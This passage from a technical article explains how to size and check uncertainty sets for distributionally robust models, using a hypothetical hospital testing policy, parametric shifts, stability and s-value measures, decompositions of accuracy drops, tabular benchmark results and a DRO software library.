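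The formula also gives the largest s that includes a given policy. If the policy changes p to q, s can be at most the smaller of p/q and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for each type of patient. For the shortage, in which doctors test 50% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, s can be at most 0.6. The limit is the same for the generous policy, in which they test 90% and 50%. But a set that contains both policies also contains their least favourable combination, in which doctors test 50% of the sick and 50% of the healthy. Its error rate is 0.35, compared with 0.31 and 0.19 for the two original policies.

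### Implausible worst cases

At s = 0.3, the set includes every possible testing policy. The worst one tests all healthy patients and no sick ones, which no hospital would do.

Thams and colleagues report the same problem in their simulated hospital, where doctors test about 27% of the healthy and leave about 27% of the sick untested. For any share below 0.27, the worst case is again the policy of testing only the healthy. (They once state this condition as α < 0.27 in the introduction to their appendix, but their derivation shows that it applies to 1 − α, which is s.) The model's accuracy falls from 75% to 16%. This is lower than the 40% in the hypothetical hospital because the simulated test is less accurate and the model relies more on whether a doctor ordered it.

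A larger s excludes the absurd policy of testing only the healthy, but it also excludes some reasonable ones. If the hospital tested everybody, the share of healthy patients tested would rise from 30% to 100%, which requires s = 0.3. If it stopped testing altogether, the share of sick patients left untested would also rise from 30% to 100%, which requires the same s. Both changes could happen, and testing everybody would lower the error rate to 0.20. Any s that allows them also allows testing only the healthy, because s limits the testing rates of the healthy and the sick separately.

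### Shifting the log-odds of a test

A parametric robustness set avoids this by describing how the rates change together. Thams and colleagues require that the conditional distribution that may shift has the form

$$P(W\mid Z)=c(W)\exp\{\theta(Z)^\top T(W)-A(\theta(Z))\}.$$

T(W) is a summary of W, θ(Z) determines how likely each value of W is for a given Z, and A makes the probabilities add up to 1. This form is a conditional exponential family. It imposes no restriction on a variable with two values, such as whether a test is ordered. In that case T(W) is W, and θ(Z) is the log-odds of a test for patients of type Z. For a normally distributed variable, θ can represent the mean, measured in standard deviations.

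A shift replaces θ(Z) with θ(Z) + u(Z; δ), where the analyst chooses the function u and δ is a short list of numbers. For example, if θ(Z) is the log-odds that a patient is tested, setting u = δ changes it by the same amount for everybody. Using separate numbers for sick and healthy patients allows almost any testing policy. The analyst can also let several distributions shift at once, such as the patients' ages and the testing policy.

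Each shift again amounts to reweighting the records. For a test order, the weight, or density ratio, is

$$w_\delta(O,Z)=e^{u(Z;\delta)\,O}\;\frac{1+e^{\theta(Z)}}{1+e^{\theta(Z)+u(Z;\delta)}}.$$

For a sick patient without a test and u = −1, this is (1 + 2.33)/(1 + 0.86) = 1.79, as in the earlier example of reluctant doctors.

The effect on the error rate depends on the direction of the shift. Lowering the log-odds by 1 for everybody, as in that example, raises the error rate from 0.25 to 0.33. Raising them by 1 increases testing to 86% of the sick and 54% of the healthy, and the error rate falls to 0.21. As δ goes to minus infinity, the hospital stops testing and the error rate approaches 0.50. As δ goes to plus infinity, it tests everybody and the error rate approaches 0.20. The set therefore includes policies arbitrarily close to both extremes that required s = 0.3, but none in which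 doctors test more of the healthy than of the sick.

Thams and colleagues suggest narrowing such a set in discussion with experts, and illustrate this with three versions for their simulated hospital. With no limit on either rate, the worst case is the absurd policy, where accuracy is 16%. The experts reject it, so the analyst limits the extra change for sick patients to 1 on the log-odds scale. In the new worst case nobody gets a test, and accuracy is 50%. If the experts find that unrealistic too, the analyst can allow only a uniform change that lowers the overall testing rate by at most 20 percentage points, which gives a worst-case accuracy of 69%.

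This procedure makes the assumptions visible, since experts can judge a testing rate more easily than a share or a divergence. It also lets the experts, and a developer who wants a good result, rule out every shift that looks bad for the model. A reviewer should ask for the reasons behind each restriction, and preferably for limits that the experts set before they saw the model's accuracy.

### Finding the worst shift

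With one parameter, an analyst can compute the error rate for many values of δ. This is impossible with dozens of parameters, and maximising the reweighted loss is a non-convex problem that is hard in general. Large weights also make the estimate depend on a few records.

Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the expected loss near the present distribution by a quadratic function:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx \mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

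The gradient g measures how the loss starts to change in each direction, and the Hessian H how that rate of change itself changes. For a uniform shift u = δ in one variable, both are average conditional covariances under the present distribution:

$$g=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,\,T(W)\mid Z)\big],\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,\,\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top\mid Z)\big],\qquad \varepsilon=T(W)-\mathbb{E}[T(W)\mid Z].$$

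The analyst fits one model to predict the loss from Z and another to predict T(W) from Z, then averages products of their residuals. This method does not require a density ratio.

In the hospital, the variance of the test order is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both groups. A test lowers a sick patient's expected loss by 0.8 and raises a healthy patient's by 0.2. The covariances are therefore −0.168 and 0.042, and their average is g = −0.063. A similar calculation gives H = 0.042.

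| Change in log-odds | Quadratic approximation | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| −1 | 0.334 | 0.329 |
| −2 | 0.460 | 0.410 |
| −3 | 0.628 | 0.460 |

The approximation is good for small shifts and poor for large ones. At −3 it exceeds 0.50, the error rate without any tests. For a uniform shift in one variable, Thams and colleagues bound the error by

$$\tfrac12\,\|\delta\|^2\;\sup_{0\le t\le1}\sigma\big(H_{t\delta}-H\big),$$

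where σ is the largest absolute eigenvalue and H with the subscript tδ is the Hessian part of the way to the shifted distribution. The approximation is thus accurate if the shift is small or the curvature of the loss hardly changes along the way. At −1 the bound is 0.02 for the hospital, about four times the actual error.

The remaining task is to maximise the quadratic function over all δ with a length of at most λ. This is the trust-region problem from optimisation, and specialised algorithms solve it in polynomial time even when the function is not concave. If the solution lies on the boundary, it satisfies

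$$(\nu I-H)\,\delta=g$$

for some number ν no smaller than the largest eigenvalue of H, so the search over many parameters reduces to a search for ν. An analyst can replace the ball by an ellipsoid to allow larger shifts in some directions than in others.

For the hospital, with separate parameters for the two groups and λ = 1, the solution lowers the log-odds by 0.98 for the sick and raises them by 0.19 for the healthy. Doctors then test 47% of the sick and 34% of the healthy, and the error rate is 0.35. Most of the permitted shift goes to the sick, because leaving a sick patient untested reduces accuracy more than testing a healthy one.

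### The experiment with generated faces

Thams and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from images of faces, to see whether the classifier relied on attributes such as baldness or lipstick, whose relation to gender may change. To measure the true effect of any shift, they trained a generative network on CelebA photographs and used it to generate new faces with specified attributes. Eight attributes could shift, and each had a separate log-odds for every combination of its causes, giving 31 parameters in total. With λ = 2, a shift could change one of these log-odds by 2 or all 31 by 0.36 each.

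The search was repeated on 100 samples of 1,000 images. The quadratic method found shifts that reduced accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average, from 91.2% to 87.4%, while searching the reweighted loss directly found shifts that reduced it by only 2.2 points. The quadratic method took 0.01 seconds instead of 2.14 seconds and found the more harmful shift in 96% of the samples. A typical shift from the quadratic method made baldness more common among older women and less common among young men, and it did more damage than any of 400 random shifts of the same length.

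The direct search did worse because it tended to choose shifts for which the reweighted estimate was too low by chance. As a result, it predicted an accuracy of 82.1% when the true figure was 88.9%. The contrast grows as larger shifts are allowed.

| λ | Quadratic search: actual accuracy | Quadratic estimate | Reweighted estimate | Direct search: actual accuracy | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
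| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

The most reliable procedure is to find a shift with the quadratic method and then estimate its effect by reweighting, which was off by only about two points even at λ = 10. But at that size the direct search found shifts that were more harmful, so the shift found by the quadratic method may not be the worst within the limit.

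The advantage also depends on the type of variable. In a simulation of laboratory testing, reweighting stayed accurate for large changes in testing, while the quadratic approximation became inaccurate. For a change in the patients' average age, the reweighted estimate became very unstable. If the loss is itself a normally distributed variable and its mean shifts by three standard deviations, the reweighted estimate has more than 800 times the variance of the quadratic one.

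### What a parametric set can miss

The analyst has to know which form the change will take, and the data have to contain the variables that change. The experiment with faces covers a new relation between age and baldness, but not a new camera that makes all faces look different. The analyst also still has to choose λ, and its meaning depends on which parameters describe the change. Lowering all log-odds by 1 has length 1 if a single parameter describes the change, but length 1.41 if the sick and the healthy have separate parameters.

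The false confidence that Thams and colleagues warn about can easily arise in the hospital. For uniform changes of up to 1 in the log-odds of testing, in either direction, the hospital's worst-case error rate is 0.33. But if overworked staff start to test 30% of all patients regardless of their symptoms, the log-odds fall by 1.69 for the sick and don't change for the healthy, and the error rate is 0.41. The shortage isn't a uniform change either, since it lowers the log-odds by 0.85 for the sick and by 1.35 for the healthy. Its error rate of 0.31 is below 0.33, but the set of uniform changes didn't guarantee that.

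A set defined by a share s needs no such assumption about how the rates move together. If its worst case is acceptable for a moderate s, a parametric form is unnecessary. Otherwise, a parametric set can help show whether the unacceptable result comes from a policy that a hospital might adopt.

### Sizes from other sites and past data

An analyst who knows the testing rates at other hospitals can calculate the share s that includes them. If another hospital orders a test for 23% of every type of patient instead of 11%, then s = 0.11/0.23 = 0.48 is small enough to include it. On the log-odds scale, the same change is an increase of 0.88. In their sepsis study, Subbaswamy and colleagues matched only the overall testing rate in the worst case, which gave s = 0.39.

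To be sure that the set includes the other hospital's policy, the analyst needs that hospital's testing rates for each type of patient. If Z includes the disease, the analyst also needs diagnoses for untested patients. Even with these data, a future policy may fall outside the current range of policies, particularly if all the hospitals would face the same shortage.

When there are no data from elsewhere, experts may still be able to judge how much each measurement might change. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses such judgements to set the transport costs in a Wasserstein-type set. Suppose experts are 90% certain that a measurement will change by no more than 10 units. The method assumes that larger changes are exponentially rarer, and sets the cost per unit to −log(1 − 0.9)/10 = 0.23. If the experts are equally certain of a limit of 5 units, the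 cost doubles, so the worst case will change that measurement less. The method needs a range and a degree of certainty for every variable, and its result depends on how good those judgements are.

The size can also be learned from past data, but a smaller learned set isn't necessarily better. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) compared two methods on 4,000 simulated tasks, most of which involved unfamiliar covariates or a wrong model. Both aimed to include the true distribution 95% of the time. By a numerical proxy, a set that adapted to the covariates included it in 70% of the tasks, and a simpler set that ignored them included it in 89%. In another test, where the radius adjusted over time, one procedure took 123 observations to recover from an abrupt change and another took 292.

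### Sizes from known groups

For joint and marginal DRO, a natural choice of s is the share of the smallest group that the model should serve. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives an example with data on the blood thinner warfarin. If a model should work for patients of every race aged 50 or older, the smallest of these groups has a share of 5%, so s can be 5%.

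The analyst needs only the approximate sizes of the groups, which a census or a hospital's annual report may provide even if the records contain no group labels. But the analyst cannot use this argument to justify a value of s for a change in testing policy, because a share in conditional DRO isn't the size of a group.

### A curve over all shares

Instead of choosing one size, an evaluator can report the worst-case risk for all of them. Subbaswamy and colleagues plotted the sepsis model's accuracy against s, and next to it the testing rate in each worst case, so that a reader could see what a given share meant in practice. For the hospital and a change in testing policy, the curve is

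$$R(s)=0.10+\frac{0.15}{s}\qquad\text{for } 0.3\le s\le 1,$$

and it stays at 0.60 for smaller shares. This approach needs no data beyond the evaluation records, but it leaves the decision to the reader. Li and colleagues also question the estimator that Subbaswamy and colleagues use for such curves. They write that it isn't debiased, contrary to what its inventors claim, and that the proof contains important errors. Until somebody settles this, it would be unwise to rely on the exact width of the confidence intervals.

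A reader who knows the highest acceptable loss can reduce the curve to one number, the smallest share at which the worst-case risk is still acceptable. Li and colleagues call this number a certificate of robustness. A smaller certificate is better because the model then works for smaller subpopulations. For the hospital, the certificates depend strongly on what may shift.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Testing policy | All covariates, P(X) | Everything |
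|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | Any share | 0.63 |

With a limit of 0.40, the model passes for every change in P(X). For the testing policy, the reviewer can translate the certificate of 0.50 back into testing rates. The error rate stays acceptable as long as doctors test at least 40% of the sick and at most 60% of the healthy. A hospital can check these rates against its plans.

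### The smallest harmful shift

The certificate starts from an acceptable loss and asks for a share. One can do the same with a divergence. Namkoong and colleagues define the stability of a system as the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence that raises its expected loss to a limit y:

$$I_y=\inf_Q\{D(Q\|P):\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ge y\}=\sup_{\tau}\{\tau y-\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\tau\ell}]\}.$$

The second form has a single unknown, τ, and we can estimate it from the losses alone. The closest harmful distribution multiplies the probability of each case by a factor proportional to e^(τℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that case, so the weight grows smoothly with the loss.

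With y = 0.40, the closest harmful distribution for the hospital multiplies the weight of every misclassified patient by 1.6 and every other weight by 0.8. Its divergence is 0.4 log 1.6 + 0.6 log 0.8 = 0.054. If only the testing policy may change, the smallest harmful shift has a divergence of 0.141, and doctors then test 35% of the sick and 38% of the healthy. The shortage has a divergence of 0.102. Because this is below 0.141, the stability for policy changes guarantees that the error rate during the shortage stays below 0.40. The joint stability, 0.054, is too small to guarantee this.

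Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, use the same idea to ask whether a statistical finding would survive in another population. Their s-value, which is unrelated to the share s, is e raised to minus the smallest divergence that brings a parameter, such as the effect of a treatment, to zero. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift could remove the effect. For the mean of a variable Z, it is

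$$\inf_\tau \mathbb{E}[e^{\tau Z}],$$

a convex problem with one unknown. If Z is normally distributed with a mean of 0.1 standard deviations, the s-value is e^(−0.005) = 0.995. In a sample of 10,000 patients, this mean would be ten standard errors from zero and the p-value would be minute. More data reduce the sampling error, but they don't make the effect less fragile when the population changes.

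A directional version of the s-value lets only one variable's distribution change, by replacing Z with its expected value given that variable. Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same regression slope and p-value, illustrates the difference. For the first dataset, the s-value is 0.465 if everything may change and 0 if only the covariate's distribution may change, so no shift in the covariate alone could bring the slope to zero. For the second, which follows a curve, both values are 0.63. Directional values can also help an analyst decide what data to collect about a new site. If an estimate is sensitive to the age distribution, for example, even knowing the average age there would help to correct it.

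Computing the s-value can be a non-convex problem for parameters that aren't simple averages. Gupta and Rothenhäusler offer a simpler calculation that gives a lower bound. A high bound proves that the parameter is unstable, but a low bound is inconclusive.

With these measures, the user specifies a limit on the loss, or a finding that might reverse, instead of the size of the shift. Namkoong and colleagues argue that people can judge a tolerable loss more easily than a divergence. They are right, but the result is a divergence, so somebody still has to decide whether a shift of 0.141 could happen. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest, from experience, treating s-values above 0.6 as a warning, but add that the threshold should depend on the expected shift. An s-value of 0.6 corresponds to a divergence of 0.51, five times the shortage's.

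Comparing models is easier because it only requires a ranking. Namkoong and colleagues trained three models on US survey data from 2015 to predict whether people on low incomes had recently visited a doctor. They allowed shifts in a small set of variables, such as health status and employment, and set the limit at about three times the lowest error rate.

| Model | Test error, 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
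| Gradient-boosted trees | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |

The boosted trees had the lowest error in 2015 but also the lowest stability, and their performance fell substantially in the following years, while that of the other two models did not. They had relied too much on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed over time. Stability was less informative about the other two models, which did about equally well in later years despite their different stability scores.

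High limits can also take a lot of data to estimate, since few cases come close to them. For losses without an upper bound, such as waiting times, Namkoong and colleagues prove that beyond a certain limit every estimator converges more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2) rate.

In training, too, a developer can start from an acceptable loss. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares DRO with robust satisficing, which sets a target for the loss instead of a radius for the shift. Its error bounds favour DRO when the size of the shift is known but the direction is not, because the developer can set the radius to match the size. When the direction is known but the size is very uncertain, they can favour robust satisficing. This second case includes a hospital that expects a shortage and knows that doctors will order fewer tests, but not how many fewer.

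## Checking the choice against shifts that occurred

Once a second hospital has used the model and recorded its patients' diagnoses, the analyst can measure how much the error rate changed and look for which part of the distribution shifted. If the uncertainty set held that part fixed, its bound did not apply to this shift, and a larger share or radius would not have made it apply. However, *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that developers often have no access to post-deployment data, for example when a company enters a new market.

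### Splitting a rise in the error rate

Suppose the second hospital has the same kinds of patients and the same laboratory as the first, but its doctors are the reluctant ones from the earlier example, whose log-odds of ordering a test are lower by 1. The model's error rate is 0.329 there and 0.250 at the first hospital.

One way to explain the rise of 7.9 percentage points is to change one thing at a time. With the second hospital's mix of positive, negative and missing tests, but the first hospital's error rate for each, the overall error rate would be

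0.198 × 0.097 + 0.101 × 0.368 + 0.701 × 0.300 = 0.267.

The new mix of covariates therefore accounts for 1.7 points of the rise. The other 6.2 points come from changes in the error rates, which fell from 10% to 7% after a positive test but rose from 37% to 46% after a negative one and from 30% to 38% without a test. By this calculation, about a fifth of the rise is covariate shift and four fifths is outcome shift, although only the testing policy changed.

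The split between outcome shift and covariate shift depends on the order of the steps. If the analyst first applies the second hospital's error rates to the first hospital's mix of patients, the error rate rises to 0.300. Outcome shift then accounts for 5.0 points and covariate shift for 2.8. The two splits differ because the second hospital has many more untested patients, whom the first calculation counts at the old error rate of 30% and the second at the new rate of 38%.

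### A shared distribution of covariates

Sometimes neither calculation is possible. If the second hospital had stopped testing, nobody could know the model's error rate there after a positive test, so the analyst could not apply that hospital's error rates to the first hospital's patients. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) therefore compares the two sites only on covariate values that occur at both.

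Let P be the first site's distribution, Q the second's, and R_P(x) and R_Q(x) the conditional risks. The method introduces a third distribution of X, the shared distribution S, with density

$$s(x)\propto\left(\frac{1}{p(x)}+\frac{1}{q(x)}\right)^{-1},$$

where p and q are the densities of X at the two sites. The shared density is high where a value of X is common at both sites, and zero where the value is missing from either. The change in expected loss is then the sum of three terms:

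$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{S}[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_{P}[R_P]}_{\text{covariates, } P\to S}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{S}[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{outcomes}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_{S}[R_Q]}_{\text{covariates, } S\to Q}.$$

In the two hospitals' shared distribution, 25% of patients have a positive test, 14% have a negative test and 61% have no test. The model's error rate on this mix is 0.258 with the first hospital's conditional risks and 0.314 with the second's. The difference between these rates is the second term, 5.6 percentage points. The first and third terms are 0.8 and 1.4 points.

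| Method | Covariate part, points | Outcome part, points | Outcome share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariates first | 1.7 | 6.2 | 79% |
| Outcomes first | 2.8 | 5.0 | 64% |
| Shared distribution | 2.2 | 5.6 | 72% |

(The parts don't always add up to 7.9 because of rounding.)

The shared distribution solves the problem of missing values, but the decomposition is still partly a matter of convention. The first covariate term uses the old conditional risks and the last uses the new ones, and Cai and colleagues concede that the division between these two terms can be somewhat arbitrary. S could also be defined differently, for example as proportional to the smaller of the two densities, though in their experiments the choice made little difference to the conclusions.

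If the second hospital stopped testing, S would contain only untested patients. The error rate would rise by 25 points, 5 from the first covariate term and 20 from the outcome term. If the second hospital instead used a new type of test that can return "inconclusive", the first hospital would have no such records, so any errors on them would count towards the last covariate term. We cannot tell from the data whether the outcome given that result would have differed at the first hospital.

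### Estimating the split from records

Simple counts are enough when there are three types of patient. For records with many covariates, the analyst pools the two sites and trains a classifier to predict, from X alone, which site a record came from. Let π(x) be the predicted probability that it came from the second site. If both sites contribute equally many records, the analyst weights each record from the first site in proportion to π(x) and each record from the second in proportion to 1 − π(x). The weighted average losses at the two sites then estimate the two middle quantities, E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q].

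In the hospital example, old records get a weight of 0.58 without a test, 0.39 with a positive one and 0.35 with a negative one. If a fraction α of the pooled records comes from the second site, the weight for old records becomes

$$\frac{\pi(x)}{(1-\alpha)\,\pi(x)+\alpha\,(1-\pi(x))}.$$

A record that clearly belongs to one site gets a weight close to zero. This avoids the very large weights that can arise when an analyst directly reweights old records to match the new site.

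Under regularity conditions, the estimates are approximately normal even if the classifier converges as slowly as n^(−1/4), so the analyst can calculate confidence intervals, though these can be wide. With 500 diagnosed patients at the second hospital, the 95% interval for its error rate alone is ±4.1 points, more than half of the total rise.

### Finding the testing policy

A split into covariates and outcomes cannot identify the testing policy as the cause, because the policy affects both parts. The method also works with other variables in place of X, including the label, and two further splits then locate the change.

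If disease replaces X, the marginal part is zero because half of the patients at each hospital are sick, so the whole rise comes from the conditional part. If disease and test order together replace X, the whole rise comes from the marginal part. The conditional part is zero because the model has the same error rate at both hospitals in each of the four groups that these variables define. Since neither P(Y) nor P(L | O, Y) contributed to the rise, it comes from the change in P(O | Y).

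The analyst can now check the size as well. The largest weight in this shift is 1.79, for sick patients without a test, so a policy set with s = 0.56 just includes the shift. The worst-case risk over that set is 0.37, and the observed error rate of 0.329 is within that bound.

This check requires diagnoses for untested patients at both hospitals. A part equal to zero shows only that the corresponding shift didn't change the average loss. If the second laboratory missed more cases but raised fewer false alarms, the two changes could cancel, so the analyst should also compare the test's accuracy at the two sites.

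### From the cause to a remedy

Cai and colleagues devised the split to help developers choose a remedy. They tested it on census data with a model that predicts whether a person has a job, and created most of the shifts themselves so that they knew the right answer.

In one case, the researchers trained a model on people in West Virginia without education as a covariate. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people are more educated. Using the split, the researchers attributed much of this drop to an outcome shift. After they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

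In two other cases, the age distribution changed. A model trained only on people aged 25 or younger had an accuracy of 66% in the general population, and most of the loss was in the last covariate term, which covers cases that were rare or absent in training. New data from all ages raised the accuracy to 73%. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young ones, the first covariate term was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised the accuracy from 69% to 80%.

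The method can also explain why a remedy failed. DANN trains a neural network to make its internal representations of old and new cases indistinguishable. On satellite images from later years, it reduced the loss due to a shift in these representations. But it increased the loss due to a changed relation between representation and label, and the model was no more accurate than an ordinary one.

New labels may not help even when the outcome part is large. At the hospital with the reluctant doctors, the best rule is still to predict "sick" only after a positive test, because most patients without one are healthy. Retraining could correct the model's probabilities but could not lower its error rate of 0.329.

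A different measure shows this directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, define the relative regret of a model f_P trained on P as

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f_P(X),Y)]}{\min_f \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)]}-1.$$

Relative regret compares the old model with the best one for the new site. It is zero for the reluctant doctors. Under the worst testing policy at s = 0.5, 60% of untested patients are sick. The best rule predicts "sick" for them and has an error rate of 0.30. The old model's error rate is 0.40, so its relative regret is 33%.

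### Shifts in real tabular data

The largest body of evidence on shifts that occurred comes from the same study by Liu and colleagues. The first version covered 22 methods, with about 86,000 configurations, on five datasets from the US census and traffic records. A later version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, extended this to 45 methods, 90,000 configurations, eight datasets and 172 pairs of training and target distributions. The methods include ordinary linear models, neural networks, tree ensembles, DRO and methods for imbalanced or unfair data.

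The first version examined 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Using the split described above, the researchers attributed more than half of the loss to outcome shift in 87% of them, though the paper's introduction gives 80%. The table shows eight of the settings, with the loss measured for XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method. The last column gives the share of variation in target accuracy, across methods and configurations, that is explained by a linear fit on training-site accuracy.

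| Task | Trained on → used on | Loss of accuracy, points | Outcome share | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income | California → South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
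| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly young → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers constructed the last shift by changing the age mix within California, because covariate shift dominated so few of the natural shifts. They suspect outcome shifts are common in tables because tables leave out important variables. A photograph or a text usually contains most of what is needed to predict its label, so the finding may not carry over to images and language. A large outcome share can also come from a changed decision that is already among the covariates, as with the two hospitals, so it does not by itself justify a set that lets P(Y | X) change in every direction.

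In the Puerto Rico example, the researchers fitted one model of income for each of the two places on the shared distribution, then used a small decision tree to describe the people for whom the models disagreed most. Many had a college education and worked in fields where language matters, such as management, law or education. Adding a variable for English reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1.

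The robust methods had no comparable success. In the first version, DRO's results varied greatly with its settings, and methods for imbalance and fairness performed much like the XGBoost models they were based on. Tree ensembles were competitive, although they too lost accuracy. The later version concludes that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that the model class and tuning mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

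*Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a talk by Namkoong based on this work, describes an analysis of how the performance of 10,000 DRO models relates to the model class, the type and radius of the uncertainty set, the outcome share of the shift and how settings were chosen, adjusting for differences between tasks and states. The model class had the largest effect, and tree models performed far better than the others. The effect of the uncertainty set was inconsistent and changed with the outcome being predicted.

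### What the results mean for DRO

These results are evidence against using a standard DRO method in the hope that it will help with whatever shift occurs. They are weaker evidence about sets matched to a known kind of change, because most of the sets compared were not chosen that way. Namkoong calls the usual choice of set arbitrary and "primarily driven by mathematical convenience". For a DRO model trained on Californian data, he found that the worst-case distribution matched none of the real target states.

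*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* gives a theoretical reason why the match matters. For Wasserstein sets of radius r, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* bounds the excess loss at the target by

$$L\cdot\inf_{P\in\mathcal{B}(P_S,r)}d_W(P,P_T)+C_2(r)+C_n.$$

The first term is the distance from the set to the target P_T, multiplied by a constant L that limits how fast the loss can change. The second is the penalty for robustness, which grows with r, and the third does not depend on r. Enlarging the set helps only while the first term falls faster than the second rises.

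The paper's simulation of a shop with two products shows the same thing. Running out of the second product costs more, so DRO orders more of it. When demand for that product rises, DRO does better than ordinary training, unless the assumed shift is much too large. When demand rises mainly for the first product, DRO has ordered extra stock of the wrong product, and it does worse the more the analyst overstates the size of the shift.

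In the hospital example, the rule that predicts "sick" whenever a doctor has ordered a test was the best protection against the three policies considered at the start. Under the reluctant doctors' policy, which was not one of the three, the rule's error rate is 0.337. This is above its guarantee of 0.30 and slightly worse than the original model's 0.329.

The choice of accuracy measure also matters, because DRO is designed to keep the worst-case loss low. Average accuracy over real targets, or accuracy at one of them, doesn't test this directly. The lowest accuracy over all target states is a closer test, and Namkoong reports that DRO was unreliable by this measure too. However, when he trained tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution of a Kullback-Leibler set, their accuracy in the worst of 50 states improved for the health-insurance task. Their overall accuracy across the states fell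 a lot. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm failing in a single state would do, which average accuracies don't measure.

A third difficulty is tuning. DRO adds at least one setting, the size of the set, which a developer without target labels has to choose using data from the training site. These data can be a poor guide. For traffic accidents, the last column of the earlier table shows that accuracy in California explains only 4% of the variation in accuracy in Oregon. Liu and colleagues found that even a small validation sample from the target helps a great deal. But a developer with such a sample knows something about the actual shift, and could instead use the labels in simpler ways, such as adding them to the training data. Comparisons that tune on target labels show what DRO could achieve with good settings, but a developer without those labels should expect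 the results obtained by tuning on source data.

### Sets for selected variables

A few case studies in the same talk are the experiments most closely related to joint, marginal and conditional sets. In one, Namkoong trained linear classifiers to predict income for people under 25 and tested them on older age groups. He used marginal DRO but let only a few covariates shift, starting with those that differed most between the age groups. In another, on health insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana, the set allowed the distribution of the outcome given income to change, which was the relation that had shifted most.

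In both, performance varied a lot with the variables selected. This supports the view that the choice of what may change matters, but also means a poor choice can cancel the benefit. The selection used differences observed between the training and target groups, so a developer who has not seen the target would have to rely on knowledge of the process instead, such as a causal graph.

Research since then has added little direct evidence. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compares XGBoost with TabPFN v2, a neural network pretrained for tabular data. It uses nine datasets from the study by Liu and colleagues and from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, a collection of 15 tasks. XGBoost was more accurate under both types of shift, and both models were more accurate under covariate shift than under outcome shift. That agrees with the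 study by Liu and colleagues, but the two types of shift involve different datasets, so the difference may partly reflect how hard the prediction tasks are.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (October 2026) reports average and worst scores on five datasets. Its comparison partly qualifies the emphasis on model class.

| Model | Average score | Worst score |
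|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| TabICL, a pretrained model | 73.6 | 47.5 |

The choice among these models changes the worst score by less than 3 points, while the gap between the average and the worst score is at least 26 points for each model. Choosing a better ordinary model therefore leaves most of the gap in place. The ranking also changes between datasets. XGBoost's worst score is 7 points above the neural network's on the Adult census data but 8 points below it on the Bank data.

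*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* proposes a DRO method that, like factored DRO, sets separate limits on covariate and outcome shift. It presents the method as an illustration of how to plan for both kinds of shift, which is a different task from ranking uncertainty sets. There still seems to be no benchmark that compares joint, marginal and conditional sets on the same real shifts, with the same model class and tuning rules.

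### Software

Until recently, such a comparison required a lot of programming. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a free Python library, dro, with 79 methods that combine 14 formulations of DRO with nine types of model. The library works with scikit-learn and PyTorch, two standard machine-learning packages.

| What may shift | Available sets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Kullback-Leibler, χ², total variation, CVaR, Wasserstein and others | Linear and kernel models; for Wasserstein and standard f-divergence sets also tree ensembles and neural networks |
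| P(X) | Marginal CVaR | Linear and kernel models |
| P(Y \| X) | Conditional CVaR | Linear and kernel models |
| A chosen P(W \| Z), such as a testing policy | None | None |

For the marginal and conditional sets, the library's parameter α is the share s. Marginal DRO is the smoothness-based method of Duchi and colleagues, which used to be slow because it considers every pair of records. With 10,000 records, a plain implementation took more than two hours, while the library takes 2.7 seconds. The conditional version assumes that each patient's threshold is a linear function of the covariates. This assumption makes the problem manageable but can be wrong when the risk depends on combinations of covariates.

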